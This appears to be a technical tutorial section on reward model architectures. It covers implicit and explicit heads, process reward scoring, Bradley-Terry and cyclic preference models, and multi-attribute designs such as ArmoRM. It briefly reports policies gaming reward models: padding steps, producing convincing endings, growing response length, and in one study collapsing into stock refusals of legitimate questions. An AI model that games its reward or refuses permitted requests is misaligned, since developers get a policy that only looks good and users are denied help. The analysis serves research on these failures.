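| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
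| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat, original | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones in every matched comparison on both the original and the paraphrased chat responses. The difference was starkest for models trained on RewardMATH and tested on RewardBench's mathematics questions, a shift that Razin and colleagues count as a change of wording within the same subject. The implicit models fell from 97% accuracy to chance, while the explicit ones stayed near 99%.

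But when models were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, implicit models did better on code after both kinds of training, and much better on one of the two mathematics tests after training on chat. The paper does not settle why. In RewardBench's code pairs, a correct program often differs from a faulty one by only a few tokens, so sensitivity to individual tokens may be an advantage there. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model scored slightly below chance on chat, so neither had learned anything useful about it, and their tie there doesn't show how they compare.

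The explicit models also scored the two responses in a pair further apart, even after the researchers put all scores on a common scale. On the original chat responses, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the other models. Wider gaps mean higher reward variance, which speeds up reinforcement learning.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, provides weaker evidence in the same direction. An implicit reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.4 on it, while an explicit one of the same size and model family averaged 68.0. The two were trained on different data, so the head may not be the cause of the gap.

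### Does an implicit model have to learn to generate?

A competing explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. Raising a response's reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so a model that rewards correct solutions would also have to learn to produce them, which is often harder than checking them.

Razin and colleagues disproved this argument by showing that an implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). They used β = 0.01, so a gap of δ = 0.1 gives a factor of about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer one time in a trillion, the implicit reward model can check answers perfectly while producing a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

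They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no one knows an efficient method for finding one in every network. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of 10 points and tested them on 200 more. The implicit models were more accurate than the explicit ones (0.993 against 0.980). However, the implicit models generated no correct cycles, even for the networks they had trained on.

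The researchers ran two further checks on a single language model with 8 billion parameters. Because an implicit reward also depends on the hidden representations of unfinished responses, they gave an explicit model the average representation over all tokens. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the pattern. A model that received the whole response and gave as its reward the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response was correct behaved much like the explicit models. The problem therefore does not come simply from using token probabilities as rewards.

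### Reading a reward for each token

An implicit reward has one practical attraction. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token gets its own reward:

r_k = β ln [π(token k | text so far) / π_ref(token k | text so far)]

If training doubles the probability of one token and halves that of the next, the two tokens get rewards of β × 0.69 and −β × 0.69. The total is zero, but a policy trained on token rewards would still learn to favour the first token and avoid the second.

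Training on whole responses produces these rewards with no extra work, but it checks only their sum. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a mismatch between fitting the model to the final label and using it to score unfinished text. The LSTM that predicted only the total reward of a run had a similar weakness, since its totals were accurate but its step rewards were poor. *Se-DPO* (2026) adds that the set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards changes a good deal during training. A reviewer who uses these rewards to explain a score may therefore get a different explanation from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

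An explicit model can score unfinished text too. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) rates each reasoning step by how much the model's score changes over that step. If the score is 1.2 before a step and 0.4 after it, the step gets −0.8. This works only if the head gives sensible scores in the middle of a response, which the usual training on complete responses doesn't ensure.

### What a step score means

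A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually in mathematics, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished response. A step score can mean two things.

A step's score can measure either whether the reasoning so far contains an error or the chance that a particular policy, continuing from that point, will reach the right answer. Developers often estimate this chance by having a model finish the solution many times and counting the successes. A wrong step that the model usually corrects later gets a low score for correctness but a high score for the chance of success.

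The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Suppose a strong model reaches the right answer in 12 of 16 attempts from some point and a weak model in 4 of 16. A reward model trained on the strong model's attempts learns a score of 0.75, which is 0.5 too high when the weak model is the policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, found this bias on problems with images. The predicted chances were too high on average when a model with 2 billion parameters finished the solutions, and more so on unfamiliar problems. Their correction combines several heads and gives more weight to the lower predictions. It raised average best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5% across four benchmarks.

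### Combining step scores

To choose between complete solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into one number. Three common rules are to take the minimum, the product or the last score. They can disagree completely:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for each of eight steps | **0.90** | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.70 | **0.57** | 0.90 |
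| C | 0.9, 0.4, 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.98** |

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score assumes that the solution is only as good as its worst step. This suits a proof, where one error invalidates the whole, but a single mistaken low score can give a good solution a low overall score.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. The product penalizes longer solutions, which is why A scores lower than B. If each score already covers the whole solution so far, the product counts an early error again at every later step.

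Using only the last score assumes that the final prediction accounts for everything earlier. That makes sense if the scores estimate the chance of success. If C contains a mistake that the writer then corrected, 0.98 is reasonable. But the rule ignores every earlier score, so it uses a process reward model as if it were an outcome model.

All three rules would agree if the labels showed perfectly whether the text so far contains an uncorrected error, and if no errors were corrected, because every label after the first error would then also show one. The choice of rule matters only because real scores are uncertain and inconsistent.

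When these rules are used to choose among solutions, the differences in results have been small. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product when choosing from eight solutions. The last score did better by 1.0 point for one generator and 0.1 for another, and the two tied for a third. The paper also cites earlier work that found little difference between the minimum and the product. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average did slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum did poorly, as one would expect if a single good step can't make up for an error. It still used the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules. The geometric mean is the product with its length penalty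 removed, and it would choose A in the table.

Combining scores across solutions can help more than changing the rule for combining step scores within each one. *SCAN* (2025) added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total, which worked better than picking the solution with the highest minimum step score. This kind of voting can work with a very small scorer. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), a two-layer network that read the generator's hidden states beat a separate process reward model with 7 billion parameters by up to 4.2 points on individual benchmarks.

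Rules for combining step scores that perform similarly in selection tests can reward different behavior in reinforcement learning. A policy rewarded with the sum of its step scores can gain by adding trivial but correct steps. If the scores are multiplied, extra steps can only lower the result, so the policy may gain by merging several steps into one. If only the last score counts, the policy needs only a convincing ending. Even selection can go wrong with a weak reward model. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports that, with a standard 1-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 43.6% when the model chose from 8 solutions to 29.5% when it chose from 128.

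### Learning step scores from final answers

The rule for combining step scores has a larger effect when it is part of training. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a process reward model using only whether each final answer was right. After each step, their model predicts the probability that the solution so far contains an error. The combining rule turns these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares that prediction with whether the final answer was right.

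The natural rule is to take the maximum over the steps, since a solution is wrong if any step is wrong, but a model trained this way learned to make useful predictions only after the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else. The text at the last step contains the entire solution, so the model could fit the labels from there alone, which in effect made it an outcome reward model.

They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which higher error probabilities get more weight:

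weight of step t = exp(p_t / α) / (sum of exp(p_j / α) over all steps j)

Suppose three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the last step gets 53% of the weight and the pooled prediction is 0.52. With α = 0.2, it gets 96% and the prediction is 0.87. A small α approaches the maximum, and a large one approaches the plain average. Every step keeps some weight, so the early steps still affect the prediction. But a large α also makes the model more likely to flag correct steps in solutions that go wrong later.

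Jia and colleagues compared this model with others built on the same two language models, including an implicit process reward model that also learned only from final answers. One test measured how well each model found the first error in a solution, using an F1 score that balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Reward model | F1, 3-billion trunk | F1, 7-billion trunk |
|---|---|---|
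| Implicit | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Explicit, steps labelled by repeated completion | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Explicit, weighted pooling | 37.6 | 40.2 |

They chose α using one of the four parts of this benchmark, so the averages slightly overstate how well their method works. The explicit model did worse than the implicit one when trained on labels from repeated completion, probably because those labels measure the chance of success, while the test is to find the first error. What the step score was trained to measure mattered at least as much as the type of head.

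The models ranked differently on selection. Across three generators and several values of n, the implicit model averaged 49.6%, slightly below a simple majority vote at 50.2%. The explicit model with completion labels reached 53.8%, and the one with weighted pooling reached 55.2%. For the weakest generator, the implicit model's accuracy fell from 19.0% to 17.6% as n rose from 8 to 64, while weighted pooling's rose from 25.0% to 35.4%. Because the implicit model adds up token rewards and the pooled model emphasizes the worst steps, this comparison can't separate the effects of the head and the combining rule.

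## Scoring responses one at a time or comparing them in pairs

Most of the reward models described so far score each response separately. The Bradley-Terry model then compares two responses by subtracting one score from the other. A designer can instead build the comparison into the network, which removes an assumption about people's preferences but makes the output harder to use for training a policy.

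### What a single score assumes

Scores put all the responses to a prompt in a single order, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. This property is called transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that only the difference between two scores matters, so for any three responses, the probabilities for two of the pairs determine the probability for the third. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds for each pair are 4 to 1. The odds for A over C must then be 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If people choose A over C only 85% of the time, the model can still get the ranking right, but some of its probabilities will be wrong.

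*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Each response has a fixed value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a prediction of 73% for response A means that 73% of annotators would pick A every time. The same formula follows if all annotators agree on the values but their individual choices vary randomly, so a good fit doesn't show which account is true.

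Pukdee and colleagues start from the dataset instead. They prove that the formula holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. A response that makes up 3% of the preferred responses and 1% of the rejected ones then has a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. They warn that the formula may not fit if a developer creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

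More data does not fix a poor fit between scores and preferences. Pukdee and colleagues built synthetic preferences that no set of scores could match. When they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With preferences that scores could match, the same increase reduced the error from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

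A model that scores responses one at a time needs less data than one that compares them in pairs. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but 15 score differences determine all the predictions, so comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about A and C. This works only if the training comparisons are connected to the ones the model will later predict. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear head on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four heads on general chat. Two datasets that emphasize safety gave large score gaps but were weakly connected to the test comparisons, and their heads were 74% to 75% accurate. A third dataset gave smaller gaps but had the strongest connections, and its head was 78% accurate. Training on data from the same source as the test gave 82% accuracy.

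### A cycle that no score can fit

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time, and the data contain each pair equally often. The three score gaps, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), always add up to zero. The expected loss for each pair is the same bowl-shaped function of its gap, so the average loss is lowest when all three gaps are equal, which means they are all zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives equal scores, predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that could predict 90% for each pair would have a loss of

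−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

If the data contain some pairs more often than others, the model will give the responses unequal scores, which create a false ranking. Spearing and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the model ranks rock first if the data contain rock against scissors more often than the other pairs. In the 90% cycle, if the data contain A against B twice as often as each other pair, the best scores are about 0.33 for A, 0 for C and −0.33 for B. A policy trained on these scores would learn to produce A, although people prefer C to A nine times out of ten.

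### Reading both responses together

The most direct alternative is a network that receives both responses at once. PairRM (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The prompt and the two responses form one input, with markers between them, and a head on the last token predicts which response is better. This design can represent cyclic preferences because it makes a separate prediction for each pair. It can also compare details directly, such as the line where two proofs diverge.

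The weakness is that swapping the two responses can change the prediction. In most language models, a token's representation depends only on the text before it, so the representation of the second response depends on the first, but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric.

A simple fix is to run the network in both orders. If f(A, B) is the log-odds that the response in first place is better, the corrected comparison is

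s(A, B) = ½ [f(A, B) − f(B, A)]

Suppose the network gives A a 70% chance when A comes first, but gives B a 45% chance when B comes first. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20, and s is half the difference, 0.52, so any constant bonus for being first cancels out. The corrected chance for A is 63%.

The number of comparisons grows quickly. The table gives the cost of comparing every pair among 16 responses, including the vector design described below.

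| Design | Network runs | Can represent a cycle | Depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 16 | No | No |
| One vector per response | 16 | Yes | No |
| Both responses as input, one order | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Both responses as input, both orders | 240 | Yes | No |

A knockout tournament would need only 15 comparisons, but when preferences are cyclic, the result depends on which responses meet first. With the three responses above, whichever one goes straight to the final wins 82% of the time.

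### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM) processes each response separately but gives it a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version, the vector has two numbers, and the log-odds that A is preferred to B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation cannot affect which response is preferred. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

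For vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. Now place the three responses 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). Then

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each response has a 70% chance of beating the next. Multiplying the scores by 2.54 raises this to 90% and gives the minimum loss of 0.325. A component of the GPM learns such a scale for each prompt. Larger versions use 4, 6 or 8 numbers and add up the results for each pair of numbers. With enough numbers, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

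Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the two-number version can't represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three members. A response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and no half-circle contains a whole cycle. With four numbers, one pair can represent the cycle and the other the winner's advantage. Huang and colleagues also state that every fixed vector size fails for some cycle, but their proof chooses the cycle's vectors in advance. With different vectors, four numbers are enough for that cycle.

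Their own design, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score to the vector:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The model would be easier to interpret if r contained the whole overall ranking and the vectors contained only cycles, but this requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Before scaling, a response's average cyclic score could therefore be as high as 0.53, compared with a maximum of 1 between any two responses. A reviewer who treated r as the full measure of quality would miss the vectors' contribution to the ranking.

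### What the tests show

Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on preference cycles built from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset in which a language model rated responses for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. For example, response A might be rated above B for honesty, B above C for helpfulness, and C above A for truthfulness. On four such datasets, the GPM was right 100% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 50% to 63%. A single score can reach at most 67%, because it can rank at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly. The test used the same prompts as training, so it shows that the GPM can represent cycles but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

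Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. The RewardBench columns come from Zhang and colleagues, and the RewardBench 2 columns from Huang and colleagues, who retrained every model.

| Model | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Llama 8B | RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | RewardBench 2, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.9 | 90.6 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPM, 2 numbers | 80.3 | 91.4 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
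| GPM, 4 numbers | 80.4 | 91.6 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| GPM, 6 numbers | 82.3 | 91.9 | – | – |
| GPM, 8 numbers | 81.0 | 91.9 | – | – |
| HRC, 2 + 1 numbers | – | – | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| HRC, 4 + 1 numbers | – | – | 57.1 | 70.7 |

On RewardBench, most of the gain comes from using two numbers instead of one, which also lets the model represent cycles. Further dimensions add at most 2 points. The ability to represent cycles can't explain the gain on this test, because RewardBench presents only one pair per prompt. A single pair contains no cycle, so a scalar score could in principle get every question right.

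The gain must come from something else in training. The unit-length vectors and the learned scale don't explain it, because removing both from the two-number Gemma model raised its average slightly, to 81.0. The loss function is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues divided the GPM's scores by 0.1 in the loss, but the Bradley-Terry loss they give has no such factor. When Huang and colleagues divided by 0.1 for every model, the GPM's advantage almost disappeared. The benchmarks also differ, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause.

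The HRC's lead is small too. Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time from four versions of their model, and the average score rose in three of the twelve cases. One reduced Llama model reached 71.3, higher than any full version. On the part of the benchmark that Huang and colleagues emphasize, where several answers are equally correct, the HRC beats the Bradley-Terry model by one question out of about a hundred with Llama and two with Gemma.

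### Whether real preferences form cycles

Imagine three runs of the cleaning robot, rated from 1 to 3 on three qualities:

| Run | Cleanliness | Care | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A person who picks whichever run is better on more qualities will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This cycle occurs within one person's judgement, and it will appear however often they repeat the comparisons.

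Three people's combined preferences can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. For example, one person judging only by cleanliness might rank three options A, B, C, another judging only by care might rank them B, C, A, and a third judging only by speed might rank them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A later section covers designs that represent such disagreement directly.

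Pooling can produce only weak cycles, however. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if the same mix of people judges every pair, the percentages who hold each preference can't average more than two-thirds. A cycle in which 90% hold each preference must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues' datasets contain perfect cycles because the criterion changes from pair to pair and the prompt doesn't specify which one applies. Adding the criterion to the prompt would remove the conflict, and an ordinary reward model could then fit the data.

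Noise also creates cycles. If three responses are equally good and a person guesses once for each pair, a cycle appears 25% of the time. If there is a true ranking and each choice has a 75% chance of being right, a cycle appears 19% of the time. A model that receives both responses as input can also create a cycle by picking whichever comes first, if the pairs arrive as A–B, B–C and C–A. To show that a cycle is real, researchers would need the same people to judge each pair repeatedly, in both orders and by the same criterion.

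The best measurements come from competitions. Spearing and colleagues' model allows some pairs of teams to depart from the Bradley-Terry prediction, and it predicted unseen games better than the standard model in each of nine seasons of American League baseball. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) studied professional matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game. In their best predictive model, more than 70% of triplets of players violated stochastic transitivity. Stochastic transitivity is stricter than the absence of cycles, because it also requires every player to do better against a weaker opponent than against a stronger one. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 65% of the time, the condition fails even though the ranking is clear. Lee and Chen's method also performed well on data where transitivity mostly held.

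These results may not carry over to text, because a written response can't adapt to the response it is compared with, as a StarCraft player adapts to an opponent during a match. A judge might still weigh different qualities depending on which ones differ most between two responses, but the constructed datasets don't measure how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues give several UltraFeedback examples where they argue a cycle appears even though the criteria stay the same. These examples are too few to show how common such cycles are, and their ratings come from a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

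### Training a policy from comparisons

A policy can maximize a score, but a pairwise model gives only the chance of beating a particular opponent, so the designer has to choose the opponent. The simplest choice is a fixed policy, such as the starting model. In the 90% cycle, the best policy against an opponent that always produces A is to always produce C, which loses to B nine times out of ten. Updating the opponent after each round would move the policy from C to B to A and back to C.

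Munos and colleagues proposed a game-theoretic objective for language models in 2023, which is to find the policy with the best worst-case result:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

For the cycle, the solution is to produce A, B and C with equal probability. This policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, while a policy that always produces A can win as little as 10% of the time. If one response beats all the others, the solution is to always produce that response.

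Self-play is a practical way to look for this solution. In the version that Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy generates several responses and each earns a reward equal to the share of the others that it beats. A related method that both GPM papers use, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), updates the probability of each response y by the rule

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π))

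where η is the step size. Suppose the policy produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, A wins 50%, B wins 40% and C wins 60%. With η = 1, C's probability rises to 28% and B's falls to 23%. As C becomes more common, B starts to win more often, so the policy can keep circling. The convergence proofs by Zhang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues therefore apply to the average of the policies from all rounds, which is different from the final policy.

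Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds with SPPO and with their own variant, GPO, which uses the log-odds instead of the win probability. A language model compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4-turbo's.

| Reward model size and method | Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.1 | 40.0 | 2,136 |
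| 2B, SPPO | GPM | 45.6 | 36.1 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | Bradley-Terry | 44.2 | 42.2 | 2,151 |
| 2B, GPO | GPM | 48.3 | 37.7 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.9 | 42.6 | 1,948 |
| 8B, SPPO | GPM | 41.6 | 39.5 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | Bradley-Terry | 38.6 | 40.4 | 1,969 |
| 8B, GPO | GPM | 41.5 | 39.0 | 3,249 |

The GPM led in all four comparisons before the adjustment for length and trailed in all four after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but reward models' usual tendency to favor longer responses explains the results at least as well.

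Huang and colleagues report better results for the HRC. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, policies won 40.9% of comparisons when trained with a Gemma-based Bradley-Terry model, 42.1% with the GPM and 46.8% with the HRC. The HRC policy was also trained with a schedule that multiplies the ordinary score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The cyclic part therefore had a weight of 0 in the first round and only 0.42 in the third and last. On the length-adjusted benchmark, the policy scored 44.8% with this schedule and 43.0% with equal weights. The ordinary score probably contributed more to these results than the cyclic part did.

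### Evidence on overoptimization

Neither of these training experiments tracked a gold reward, so we can't tell from them where overoptimization begins. But one of Zhang and colleagues' runs looks like overoptimization. Between the second and third rounds of GPO with the 8-billion-parameter GPM, the average response grew from 2,115 to 3,249 tokens, and the score on a separate conversation benchmark fell from 8.13 to 7.54, below the starting model's 8.03. With the Bradley-Terry model, the score barely changed, from 8.28 to 8.26.

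Sun and colleagues did use a gold reward, to test a less radical change. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly and doesn't need accurate probabilities. They therefore split each comparison into two examples, labelled the preferred response a win and the other a loss, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label, using its log-odds as the reward. This design still gives one score per response, so it can't represent a cycle. A response's score can also depend on which responses it was compared with in the data, since a mediocre response looks good if it is compared only with bad ones.

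In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on fixed representations and used them to pick the best of 500 responses, a shift of about 5.2 nats. The classifiers generally achieved a higher gold reward than the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, while human annotators disagree about 25% of the time. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the Bradley-Terry models generally did worse even though their assumption about choices was true. Sun and colleagues measured the gold reward only at n = 500, so their results don't show whether either design would peak at a larger n.

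They also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Cross-prompt pairs tend to differ more in value, so the simulated annotators made fewer mistakes. These pairs also constrain the reward offsets between prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt leave open. The annotators were simulated with a gold model that could score any response to any prompt, but people may find it much harder to compare a good poem with a good bug fix.

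## Predicting several attributes or a range of scores

A reward model with a single output has to merge cleanliness, speed and any differences between the people judging them into one number. A designer can instead give the model several outputs, either one for each attribute or a set that describes a range of possible scores.

### How ArmoRM combines nineteen attributes

Many public datasets rate responses separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers usually convert the ratings into comparisons, which discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, train on the ratings themselves. Their model, ArmoRM, combines the frozen trunk of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters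 and a new linear layer with 19 outputs, each of which predicts one attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings come from eight datasets and no response has all 19, so the squared-error loss skips the missing ones. Helpfulness appears twice, because people rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another under different instructions.

A second network, the gate, sets how much each attribute counts. It takes the trunk's representation of the prompt alone and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the attribute scores. The gate learns from about a million comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

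Suppose there are only two attributes. Response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weights (helpfulness / safety) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 | B |

The first row might suit a question about algebra and the second a question about mixing household chemicals. The choice switches when the weight on helpfulness is about 0.64. A reviewer can also see that A wins in the first row because helpfulness contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 in its favour and safety contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 against it. The weights alone would not explain the choice, because an attribute has little effect, whatever its weight, if the two responses hardly differ on it.

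Most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19, and a gate that can't output negative weights can't cancel this. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

Wang, Xiong and colleagues choose each λᵢ so that the corrected attribute has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, which in effect gives verbosity a negative weight. As with ODIN, zero correlation across a dataset doesn't guarantee zero correlation among answers to the same prompt. The λs are also fixed, so the correlation may return when a policy produces different kinds of answers.

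### What the weighted sum rules out

The list of attributes is fixed, so if people value humour and no output measures it, humour can affect the score only by shifting one of the existing outputs.

The trade-offs are additive, so for a given prompt a gain on one attribute offsets a loss on another at a constant rate, however low the other score already is. Suppose a response C scores 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Someone who requires at least 0.5 on both would choose C, since A falls short on safety and B falls short on helpfulness. But no choice of weights ranks C first, because C beats A only if the weight on helpfulness is below 0.55 and beats B only if it is above 0.73.

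The weights also depend only on the prompt. If someone asks about gardening and the response adds instructions for making a poison, the gate may already have given safety a low weight. This does prevent a policy from shifting the weights in its favour through what it writes.

For any single prompt, ArmoRM is equivalent to one linear head, as is the sum of ODIN's two heads, but ArmoRM's gate lets that head differ from prompt to prompt. When two attributes almost always rise and fall together, the gate can split the weight between them in many ways without changing the scores much, so a reviewer shouldn't read much into either weight. Interpreting the weights also assumes that each output measures the attribute it is named for, which a later section examines.

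### Whether the attributes improve accuracy

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose trunk it uses and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter reward model. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attributes, because ArmoRM's new layers had their own training data and its gate has about 6 million weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not train a single head of similar size on the same data for comparison.

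The advantage also did not hold on newer tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports six scores from five benchmarks. ArmoRM averaged 62.3, while the original single head on the same trunk averaged 64.3 and scored higher on four of the six.

A small network can replace the weighted sum. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) trained a separate expert for each of six aspects of roleplay, such as empathy, and combined the experts' internal vectors with a two-layer network. This allows trade-offs that aren't additive, but a reviewer can no longer see how much each aspect counts by reading its weight. Accuracy on roleplay rose from 56% before the experts were added to 68% afterwards. In best-of-n selection, the gold reward stayed stable up to n = 60,000, while ensembles of ordinary reward models overoptimized to varying degrees. However, the experts learned from extra labels produced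 by a commercial language model, which the ensembles did not have.

### One head, heads in sequence or heads in parallel

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three designs for scoring answers to questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and chose weights to suit the question. After some adjustment, these weights gave each answer a combined score. The three reward models shared the same 7-billion-parameter starting model:

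- The single-head model predicts only the combined score.
- The sequential model first learns the two attributes. Its trunk and attribute heads are then frozen, and a small network learns to turn the two attribute scores into the combined score.
- The parallel model has heads for both attributes and for the combined score, and trains them all together.

| Design | Accuracy on combined score | Policy's helpfulness win rate | Policy's harmlessness win rate |
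|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The accuracies are for pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2. The win rates are for the model after reinforcement learning against the starting model, so 50% means no change.

The single-head baseline had the same trunk, responses and two kinds of loss as the parallel model, but it learned one label per response instead of three. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of extra labels from that of extra heads. The policy trained on the baseline collapsed into stock refusals, even for legitimate questions, which Wen and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The collapse shows that this reward model was easy to exploit, but such a severe failure is a poor guide to how single-head models usually perform. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and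 also judged the policies.

The sequential model has a different limitation. Its last network receives the two attribute scores but not the prompt, so it can't change their weights to suit the prompt. Scores of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness combine to 1.1 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but to −0.1 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Even perfect attribute scores would therefore not determine the combined score. ArmoRM's gate avoids this problem because it takes the prompt as input.

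Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that the parallel design has the lowest error. The proof compares it with the single head by adding the information in the attribute labels to the information in the combined labels, so this comparison is an argument for more labels. The parallel design is also less transparent than ArmoRM because its combined score comes from a separate head and could rise while both attribute scores fall.

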